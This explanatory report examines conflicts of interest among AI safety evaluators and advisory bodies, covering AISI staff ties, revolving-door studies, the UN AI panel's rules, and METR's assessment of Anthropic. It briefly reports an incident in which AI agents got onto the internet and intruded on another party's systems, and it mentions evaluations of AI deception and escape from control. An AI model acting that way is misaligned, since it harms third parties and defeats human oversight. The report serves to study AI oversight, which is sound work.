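Meta has given $1 million for a group of "AI fellows" to spend a year building open-source tools for British public services, according to *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026). One project will analyse images and videos to help councils decide which repairs to make first. Another will help defence and security staff make decisions using AI that runs offline to protect sensitive data. Other projects concern healthcare and policing.

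PublicTechnology reports that Meta funds the fellowship and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, runs it. The five fellows named in the announcement come from four universities and the institute. They have no job at Meta to return to, so their tie to the company is weaker than a secondee's. None of the announced projects involves testing Meta's models.

The conflict would be more serious if a fellow advised the government on which company's AI to buy, or if Meta could choose whom to fund the following year. Neither account of the scheme covers Meta's part in choosing the fellows, so it's hard to judge how much influence the money could have.

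### What Hogarth sold, and what is known about Leung

Ian Hogarth came to AISI as an investor in AI companies, but his shares created the same conflict as a former employee's would. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out how the ministry dealt with it. In June 2023, when Hogarth took charge of the task force that became AISI, he had investments in four companies within its scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He gave up his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, as well as in Faculty, which the ministry considered out of scope. He also arranged not to gain personally from Stability AI.

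The sale price was fixed at the shares' June 2023 value, even if the sale happened later. Without this condition, Hogarth could have profited from a rise in Anthropic's value while he led the government's work on AI safety, and people might have wondered whether he had helped cause the rise.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information with his outside businesses. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed to stay out of its investment decisions about companies within AISI's scope and to have no direct economic interest in those companies, except for small, passive stakes held through a fund. A stricter agreement would have required him to leave Plural, but this one dealt with the largest financial conflict, and the ministry published its terms.

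Much less is public about Jade Leung, who left OpenAI in 2023 to become chief technology officer of AISI, which tests OpenAI's models. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser and began splitting her time between the two jobs, according to Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Markson does not report whether she had any financial interest in OpenAI or stepped aside from tests of its models.

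### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Matt Clifford helped create the task force that became AISI and preceded Leung as the prime minister's AI adviser. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. In early September 2026 he joined Anthropic to lead its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, which was already a paying customer of Anthropic.

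The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had reviewed and approved Clifford's plan to chair ARIA while working at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. He was to step back from any ARIA business that could involve a conflict of interest. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives, with outside lawyers, handled commercial discussions with the company and that Clifford had no access to those discussions. Five days after joining Anthropic, he announced his resignation as ARIA chair, following criticism from senior MPs. At the minister's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

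Critics questioned whether recusal could ever be enough for someone with both of Clifford's jobs. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister in the committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal. No one has accused Clifford of acting improperly.

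There is a good case that recusal would not have resolved the ARIA chair's conflict of interest involving Anthropic. Recusal works for occasional conflicts, but much of ARIA's research involves AI. The chair would have had to step aside often, and would still have learned things about public research plans that could be useful to Anthropic.

Clifford's earlier terms as the prime minister's adviser mostly covered his investments. According to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, he could not make new investments in AI companies and had to try to sell his shares in Faculty. He also had to stay out of investment decisions at his own venture capital firm for ten weeks after leaving the post. The published terms did not bar him from joining an AI developer for any fixed period.

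Former ministers have faced longer restrictions. Rishi Sunak, who launched AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. ACOBA, the committee that then reviewed such jobs, set its conditions in *Business Appointment Application* (2025). For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not lobby or contact the UK government on Anthropic's behalf, or advise on the company's bids for government contracts.

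These conditions limit what a company can gain from a former minister's contacts and knowledge. They do much less to address the possibility that the hope of a job influenced the minister in office. ACOBA considered that possibility and found no reason to think Sunak's job was a reward. But it had only one politician's record to examine, and this kind of influence is easier to detect across thousands of decisions.

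### Patent examiners and their next employers

Patent examiners in the US make many such decisions when they judge whether inventions deserve patents. Their work brings them into contact with the law firms that file applications for inventors, and many examiners later join one of these firms, where the pay is much better. After two years an examiner earns about $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000.

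Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the examiners' later jobs. In the 2024 revision of the paper, examiners granted applications from firms that later hired them at a rate 12.6–17.6% higher than applications from other firms, a difference of roughly 8.5 to 12 percentage points.

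The patent office assigns applications more or less at random among the examiners in a specialist group, so the difference is unlikely to arise because some examiners get easier applications from certain firms. It also remained when the researchers allowed for how generous each examiner was and how often each firm succeeded. It could still have an innocent explanation, because an examiner might admire a firm's work, approve more of it for that reason, and later want to work there.

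To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that examiners might have joined but didn't, and found that examiners also granted 6.2–11% more patents to other firms in the same postal area as their eventual employer. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, which admiration for a firm's work would not explain. The patents granted to future employers also received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign of lower quality.

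The researchers stress that none of this requires a deal. For example, an examiner who wants to live in Chicago can go easy on law firms there even if none of them has offered a job.

### When a future job makes officials tougher

Credit analysts, who judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, can also go to work for the firms they assess. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared the ratings of analysts who made this move with other agencies' ratings. They found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no inflation for the other firms these analysts rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings.

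The prospect of a better job can also make people work harder. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings from 2000 to 2009. Kempf measured the ratings' accuracy using later revisions by a separate team at Moody's. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank that issued the securities Moody's rated.

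Kempf then looked at what happened when analysts' chances of such a job changed for outside reasons, such as a sudden increase in hiring by banks. An increase of one standard deviation in those chances improved accuracy by an estimated 38–44%. But analysts who were optimistic about a bank's securities were also more likely to get a job at that bank. According to ProMarket, analysts' ratings of a future employer's securities became less accurate in their last year at Moody's.

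The strongest evidence for the optimistic view comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. On average, their results at the SEC were no weaker than their colleagues', and those who joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC had been tougher. Damages were 28% higher in the cases of lawyers who joined a firm in the top quarter for this specialism than in those of lawyers who joined a typical firm. Criminal cases and charges against the chief executive were also each about 7% more likely.

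However, enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers who joined the specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases the SEC brought, so the data would not show a lawyer helping a future employer's client by dropping an investigation.

deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms, the nearest equivalent to Leung's move. They found no systematic difference between these lawyers' results and those of their colleagues. This part of the study used only 195 combinations of lawyer and case, and the lawyers had come from law firms, not from the companies they were prosecuting. It's mildly reassuring about former employees, but no more than that.

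The most likely reason the SEC lawyers differ from the patent examiners is that their next employers wanted different things. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who can win hard cases, and an SEC lawyer can demonstrate that skill by winning them. A firm that files patent applications benefits each time an examiner approves one.

The prospect of a job at an AI company gives AISI testers reasons to be both rigorous and lenient. AI companies want people who are good at breaking safeguards, so a tester can impress them by finding a serious weakness. But the tester's next employer could easily be the company whose model is under test, and a harsh report could delay its product. Testers are probably more tempted to be lenient in work that shows less skill, such as deciding how strongly to word a conclusion.

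### How far does scarce expertise justify these ties?

A public evaluator that refused to hire anyone with company experience could end up with testers who lack the skill to find a model's dangerous abilities, which would benefit the developer as much as a biased report would. Banning staff from moving to companies afterwards can also make it harder to hire skilled people. deHaan and colleagues point out that under such a ban the SEC would probably have to pay more or settle for less talented lawyers. Tabakovic and Wollmann, despite their findings, warn that restrictions on later jobs could discourage good people from becoming examiners.

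Pay is an obstacle to these moves. Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, argues that nearly everyone the Tech Force wants to recruit has unvested shares from an employer, and that asking them to give these up would be "unworkable". Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the campaign group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, replied in Nextgov/FCW that company experts could leave their jbos and then work for the government. She also asked why the government needed them after getting rid of so many of its own technologists, more than 20,000 of whom had left in the previous year.

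Brown has the better argument about evaluators. Scarce expertise is a good reason to hire people from AI companies, but a much weaker reason to let the companies keep employing them. Leung left OpenAI to join AISI, and Hogarth gave up shares that would later have been worth a great deal of money. Some people will refuse to do the same, so governments may have to offer higher salaries. That would cost public money, but hiring testers who have jobs waiting for them at AI companies is a poor way to save it.

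### Rules for each kind of tie

A rule that works well for one of these ties may do nothing for another. For example, selling shares removes a former employee's financial interest in a company, but makes no difference to an official who owns no shares and hopes for a job there. The table lists the rules that best fit the incentives each tie creates.

| Tie to the company | Main source of pressure | Rules that fit | What they miss |
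|---|---|---|---|
| Secondee | Current pay and the job to return to | Government pays the salary; no part in testing the employer or its rivals; public list of secondees | Loyalty to the employer |
| Company-funded fellow | Renewal of the funding | Host chooses fellows and projects; no part in judging the funder | The host's own wish for more money |
| Former employee | Shares, friendships and outlook | Sale of shares at a price fixed on appointment; temporary recusal from the former employer's tests | Friendships and outlook |
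| Official who hopes to join | A possible future job | Disclosure of job talks; recusal once they begin; cooling-off period | Hopes that have not led to job talks |

Officials who hope to join a company pose the hardest problem. Recusal during job talks would not have stopped patent examiners from favouring firms that never hired them. A cooling-off period could reduce the temptation by delaying the job, but it would make working for an evaluator less attractive. Kempf therefore prefers a narrow ban on joining companies one has recently rated, which leaves most other jobs open.

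A narrow ban would be harder to design for AI testers because there are few leading developers. Someone who had recently tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be barred from many of the best jobs in the field. AISI could assign each tester to one company to limit the ban to that company, but the tester would then spend years working closely with the same people there.

Another approach is to check the work itself. Moody's had a separate team revise its analysts' ratings. An evaluator could likewise have staff who have no contact with the developer repeat some tests and compare the draft report with the final one. Nobody would need to find out where a tester hopes to work next, but the evaluator would need enough skilled people to do some of the work twice. That would be much easier for AISI than for CAISSI, which has a smaller budget.

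## How are conflicts of interest handled on AI advisory bodies?

An adviser's work is harder to check than a tester's. If AISI reports that a model broke into a network, a second team with the same model and network can repeat the test. Advisers mostly choose which subjects to cover, which evidence to trust and how strongly to word a conclusion. Two honest panels could make these choices differently, so a biased choice can look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

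The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already faced this problem. Its first thematic brief, published in September 2026, covered an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents got onto the internet and intruded on another party's systems. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel treated the incident mainly as a failure of alignment. The paper argues that it was a failure of corporate oversight and that the panel should have put more weight on companies' legal liability.

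The panel's framing could suit OpenAI, because the company seems less to blame if its model didn't follow instructions than if the company was careless. But a warning that companies can't control their models strengthens the case for regulation, which OpenAI may not welcome. The wording alone therefore can't show whether anyone's interests affected it.

In its first report, the UN's scientific panel on AI describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this description leaves out the people who build and train the systems, and that governments may copy the omission into their policies. Salvaggio acknowledges that elsewhere in the report the panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

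### Who sits on the UN panel, and who pays for it?

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and must keep doing so if appointed.

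An earlier draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final text made disclosure compulsory but dropped that phrase, so it addresses the appearance of independence less explicitly. It has no rule about what happens after a member discloses a conflict. It doesn't require recusal or the publication of members' declarations, and it doesn't bar AI company employees from serving.

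More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, the secretary-general proposed a list of 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The Inquirer reported that the US complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

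Most members of the United Nations panel are academics, but several work for companies that develop AI. The UN's *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of the software company Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat models. A few others have founded or co-founded AI businesses.

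The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) acknowledges financial and in-kind contributions from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund, but doesn't give the amounts. None of these donors is an AI developer, although the panel's founding resolution also encourages the private sector to contribute, as long as the contributions are made public.

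The panel also has some protection from UN influence. Members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, and to the United Nations University only on administrative matters.

### How the panel reaches its conclusions

The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, described its methods to the General Assembly in June 2026. According to an automatic transcript of the briefing, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the panel chose seven subjects and formed a working group on each. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. A smaller group of volunteers handled urgent editing.

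This openness makes it harder for one member to slip in a favourable passage unnoticed. But volunteers with the strongest interest in a subject may also be the most eager to write about it, and outsiders cannot see who wrote what. For example, the report cites a trade magazine article about the high diagnostic accuracy of a health assistant built on GigaChat. Neznamov may have had no part in choosing it, and the article may be a fair source, but readers cannot tell because the report does not record who stepped aside from which discussions.

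The panel works by consensus, although no member has to endorse every point. Ressa told the General Assembly that a group of 40 must "build toward the center" and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

This procedure should keep out weakly supported claims. It also gives a small group more influence than a vote would. Five company employees could not outvote 35 other members, but they could ask for more evidence or milder wording until the others gave way. There is no sign that this happened, though Ressa said that members had felt the pull of governments and of "a heavily industry-funded field".

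### Five proposals from Umeå

The most detailed criticism of these arrangements came from researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, a week after the report's release. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel asked for the public's trust without publishing enough to earn it. The panel's report named the donors but did not set out the conditions on their gifts or the interests of individual members. The researchers stressed that they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt members' integrity.

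They also questioned the choice of subjects and evidence. The report gave more space to advanced AI and catastrophic risks than to the harms and inequalities caused by existing systems, which matched the research interests of some prominent members. It warned that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. That may be hard to avoid when developers hold most of the data, but the panel could at least explain how it accounts for this.

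The researchers made five proposals:

1. Publish the method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements.
2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, submitted evidence and responses to outside experts.
3. Present competing scientific views where members disagree, and state how strong the evidence is for each.
4. Publish every member's interests and the amount and conditions of every donation, and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules for recusal.
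5. Put donations into pooled or ring-fenced funds, and separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which belongs to a UN office with its own policy mandate.

The fourth proposal addresses the largest gap. Experiments have found that audiences rarely correct for a conflict of interest after it is disclosed, so allowing a committee to keep a member out of a discussion should do more than just listing members' interests. The second proposal has a drawback that the researchers do not discuss. If the UN published records of their meetings, members from countries where it is dangerous to criticise the government or a national company might say less. Summaries that omit speakers' names would reduce this risk.

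The article's own disclosures show how small this field is. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The Omidyar Network, whose fund gave money to the panel, has also given grants to Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism.

### Ties to employers and ties to donors

In September 2026, Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies the panel had assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*). The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. Under Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest, this is not an admission of bias.

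A donor's influence on a panel member is harder to predict than an employer's. Nickel works for Meta, so his pay and career depend on a company that the panel's conclusions could affect. If a professor's laboratory relied on grants from a philanthropist who owned shares in an AI company, the professor would have a reason to please the philanthropist, but it would be harder to guess how. The philanthropist might want the company to make money, or might fund safety research because they fear what the company is building.

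The donor's influence could therefore push a panel towards stricter rules as easily as weaker ones. It could also affect which subjects seem most important, because researchers who share the donor's concerns are more likely to get grants and become prominent. This could explain the priorities that Tucker and colleagues complain about, but a sincere belief among panel members that catastrophic risks are the most urgent would explain them equally well.

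Each tie needs a different rule. A ban on company employees would remove Nickel but not the professor. A rule on donors would have to make members declare who funds their laboratories and charities as well as who pays them personally, and someone would have to check whether those funders own shares in AI companies.

### How other bodies' rules compare

The European Union has stricter rules for the scientific panel that advises its AI Office. The panel can have up to 60 experts (European Union, 2025) and can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, which may lead to an investigation. Under the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), an expert cannot be an employee of an AI provider, or have a contract with one, "which could affect their independence" during their term. The AI Act also requires each expert to publish a declaration of interests.

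An earlier, broader draft barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*. The final article names only jobs and contracts, so an expert who owns shares in an AI company may only have to declare them. Even so, the rule would probably exclude at least the five UN panel members who work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and Sberbank.

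In the US, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology advises on science policy, including AI. President Trump re-established it in January 2025 with up to 24 members. Outside members have normally served as special government employees, a category for part-time advisers. They file confidential financial reports, and a criminal law bars them from taking part in matters that affect their own finances or their employer's.

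That sounds stricter than the EU rule, but it has large exceptions. The law covers "particular matters", such as a contract or a rule for one industry, but not broad policy. A committee adviser can usually help with an industry-wide rule if the conflict comes from their regular job and the rule would affect their employer in the same way as other companies in the industry. An official can also waive the ban after certifying that the government's need for the adviser outweighs the conflict. An AI executive could therefore be barred from advising on a contract for their own company but free to advise on how strictly to regulate AI, which could be worth far more to the company.

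The board that advises AISI's Alignment Project has narrower influence because it guides a research fund's priorities. Its members at the launch in July 2025 included Zico Kolter, who also sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI became a donor to the fund seven months later. Kolter could not have declared that conflict at the launch, so advisers need to update their declarations when a donor joins as well as when they change jobs.

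Tucker and colleagues compare three older scientific bodies, which have had longer to develop their rules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

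| Body | Declarations of interest | Limits on people with ties |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Compulsory; not included in its first report | None in the founding resolution |
| EU scientific panel | Compulsory and public | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence |
| US President's council | Confidential | No part in particular matters that affect the member's finances, with exemptions and waivers |
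| Alignment Project board | No rule in the public announcements | No rule in the public announcements |
| EMA | Public database | Depend on the type of tie and the expert's role |
| WHO | Disclosed before meetings and reports | WHO can restrict or exclude an expert |
| IPCC | Confidential, with committee review | Experts must resolve a conflict, with rare exceptions |

The most important difference between the IPCC and the UN's AI panel is who sets and applies the rules. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides the policy on conflicts of interest. Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write and apply its rules themselves. They may do this well, but they would have to rule on their own conflicts as well as their colleagues'.

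Governments can also have too much control over advisory bodies. They approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues regard as a bigger threat to the IPCC's independence than its funding. In negotiations over the UN's AI panel, richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports that governments then settled for a vague resolution because they could not agree on more detailed principles. A small outside committee that rules only on conflicts of interest could fill this gap without letting governments edit the science.

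### What votes on drugs reveal

None of these comparisons shows whether industry ties change advice. The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA records each member's vote, so researchers can compare how members with and without ties voted after hearing the same evidence.

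*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the drug's maker had 49% higher odds of voting in its favour than members with no ties. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not clearly differ from those without ties.

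The effect was much larger for members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone, whose odds of a favourable vote were about five times those of members without ties. If 60% of members without ties supported a drug, these odds ratios would imply support of about 69% among members tied only to its maker and 88% among those on the maker's advisory board.

One explanation for the contrast is that ties to competing companies cancel out, because a rival would usually prefer the drug to fail. Another is that someone who works for many companies does not depend much on any of them. Companies may also hire experts who already like their drugs, in which case the tie would not have caused the vote. The FDA had also screened the members beforehand, so the study can't show how people with the most serious conflicts would have voted.

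A 2006 JAMA study of 221 FDA committee meetings, by Peter Lurie and colleagues, found that removing members with conflicts of interest would often have narrowed the margin in a drug's favour but would not have reversed any majority. This is less reassuring for a panel that writes reports by consensus, because a shift in opinion too small to change a yes-or-no vote can easily change "likely" to "possible".

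### Payments that come after the vote

Advisers who declare their interests before a meeting cannot declare money they receive afterwards. In 2018 the journalist Charles Piller used Open Payments records to investigate such payments for *Science*. Of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs, 40 later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs they had voted to approve, or from competitors. Seven of them received more than $1 million.

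These figures don't show that anyone sold a vote. Companies and the FDA both seek out leading specialists, so some advisers would have received this money anyway. Payments from a drug's competitors are also hard to interpret as rewards for approving it. But an adviser who knows that paid work for companies often follows has the same kind of incentive as an official who hopes to join a company.

The UN resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest throughout their three-year terms, including any payments they receive. It does not require them to disclose payments or jobs after they leave. Asking former members to declare these for a few years would take little effort and would let researchers repeat Piller's investigation for AI.

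### Would stricter rules leave too few experts?

The argument from scarce expertise applies to advisers as well as testers. A panel without company experts might misunderstand how developers train models or miss dangers that are obvious inside a company. Industry also funds much academic research on AI, so banning anyone with a tie to industry would exclude many professors.

That is a good argument against banning every tie, but not against banning current employees. Under the EU's rule, the UN would have had to replace at least five of its current members, and perhaps some of the company founders. It received more than 2,600 applications for 40 places, so it should have been able to find five or ten qualified replacements, although the rule might have been harder to meet in countries with few AI researchers.

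Excluding company scientists would deprive the panel of their unpublished knowledge. But they can share that knowledge without helping to write the conclusions. The EMA, for instance, can hear someone with a conflict as an expert witness, who answers questions but takes no part in the decision. The IPCC can make an exception for an expert whose contribution is unique, if it discloses the conflict and can manage it.

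A compromise is to limit the number of members with ties, for example to one or two in each working group. Pham-Kanter's results may not support choosing people with ties to several AI companies. The companies in that study were competing over whether one drug reached the market, whereas AI companies may all want the same lenient rule, in which case ties to several of them would not cancel out.

The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, from the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, warns that allegations about its authors' motives can undermine a report, however competent they are. The UN panel could reduce this risk by barring current company employees from drafting or approving text. It could invite them to give evidence instead, since its founding resolution allows it to consult outside experts.

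## What independence rules do non-government AI evaluators follow, and what do the rules miss?

Governments also rely on evaluators outside government. The best known is METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. METR counts AISI as both a funder and a partner, and it advises the EU AI Office under a paid contract.

Governments may soon rely on such organisations more. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted use of AI. According to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an agreement with the White House under which companies promised to work with outside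 auditors or evaluators. Evaluators could then do the work of public inspectors under independence rules they wrote themselves.

### What AEF-1 requires

The main set of rules is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit research group, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Other founding members include the research organisation RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and METR. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

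In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum added an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The table lists the main independence rules in the two documents.

| Subject | Rule | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The tested company did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator | AEF-1 |
| Shares | The evaluator discloses any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in it | AEF-1 |
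| Employment | The evaluator states whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the tested company or a direct competitor | AEF-1 |
| Other conflicts | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | AEF-1 |
| Ownership and business | No leading AI company owns or governs the evaluator, or does other significant business with it | Open letter |
| Payment | No payment or reward depends on the findings | Open letter |
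| Editorial freedom | The evaluator keeps full editorial control, and the company can redact only to protect certain critical interests | Open letter |

Of the four AEF-1 rules in the table, only the one on control prohibits a tie, while the other three require the evaluator to disclose ties. Experiments suggest that disclosure rules work best when people can avoid the tie they would have to disclose. An evaluator can usually keep people with second jobs off the team, but it cannot easily avoid hoping for more access.

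Some of the people who wrote the standard work for organisations it covers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits it to Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR, Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio and others. Professions often write their own rules, and these staff know the practical problems well, but they also have an interest in rules that their employers can meet.

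Outsiders have trouble checking whether an evaluator follows independence rules. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects, but the contract terms were not public, so it had to judge independence from what could be observed.

### METR's rules on money and conflicts

METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a "reasonable person" test, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Staff write down every potential conflict of interest among the people working on an assessment, and what each person did. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this record would have "materially less trust" in the result. METR aims to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

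This is a test of independence in appearance. It is broader than AEF-1's checklist because it can cover a friendship or a job offer as easily as a shareholding, but it relies on insiders to imagine how an outsider would react. Medical residents were much more likely to believe that gifts influenced other physicians than that gifts influenced them, and evaluators may likewise underestimate how much they are influenced. METR could reduce this problem by showing the list to outsiders.

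METR's funding rules are stricter than AEF-1's. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading developers or at their direction. The policy used to be looser. In an older post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from some company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

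METR does accept free use of companies' models. Companies normally charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. METR receives what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Its funding page does not give their value, so readers cannot tell how much METR would have to pay to replace them.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The fee cannot depend on the result, and Apollo does not accept grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

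Both approaches leave the evaluator open to pressure. A company that dislikes Apollo's report can hire another evaluator next time, even if it has to pay in full for this one. METR doesn't need the company's fee, but it still needs donors and access to the company's models and information. Apollo's rule on staff with financial interests is firmer than disclosure alone, and METR could adopt a similar rule without taking any company money.

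### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had to apply its rules to an unusually close engagement in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. For eleven weeks, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff working inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI.

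METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR disclosed that Anthropic had not paid it but had given it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that one member of the team was also in talks with Anthropic about a job, and links to the disclosures in METR's own assessment. METR had correctly answered "No" to the AEF-1 question about staff who also worked for the company, because the question does not cover job talks.

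Such job talks could affect an evaluator's judgement. Patent examiners and credit analysts favoured firms that later hired them, although the hope of a job can also make people more rigorous. METR was right to disclose the talks, but taking the evaluator off the assessment would have been safer, though a considerable loss for such a small team.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could say whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. It reported that it was free to share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

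Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, because rivals would want to know how a company made its research faster. But readers can't judge whether all of the redacted evidence was that sensitive without seeing it. They have to trust METR's reading of it, so METR's independence matters more than it would if the evidence were public.

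METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned about this kind of reliance on trust before the assessment came out. In a personal article, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on "opaque judgment". Experts have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so they may reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

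METR has gained better terms over time. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that this work did not count as auditing. But in October 2026, the terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) still let Anthropic veto publication altogether.

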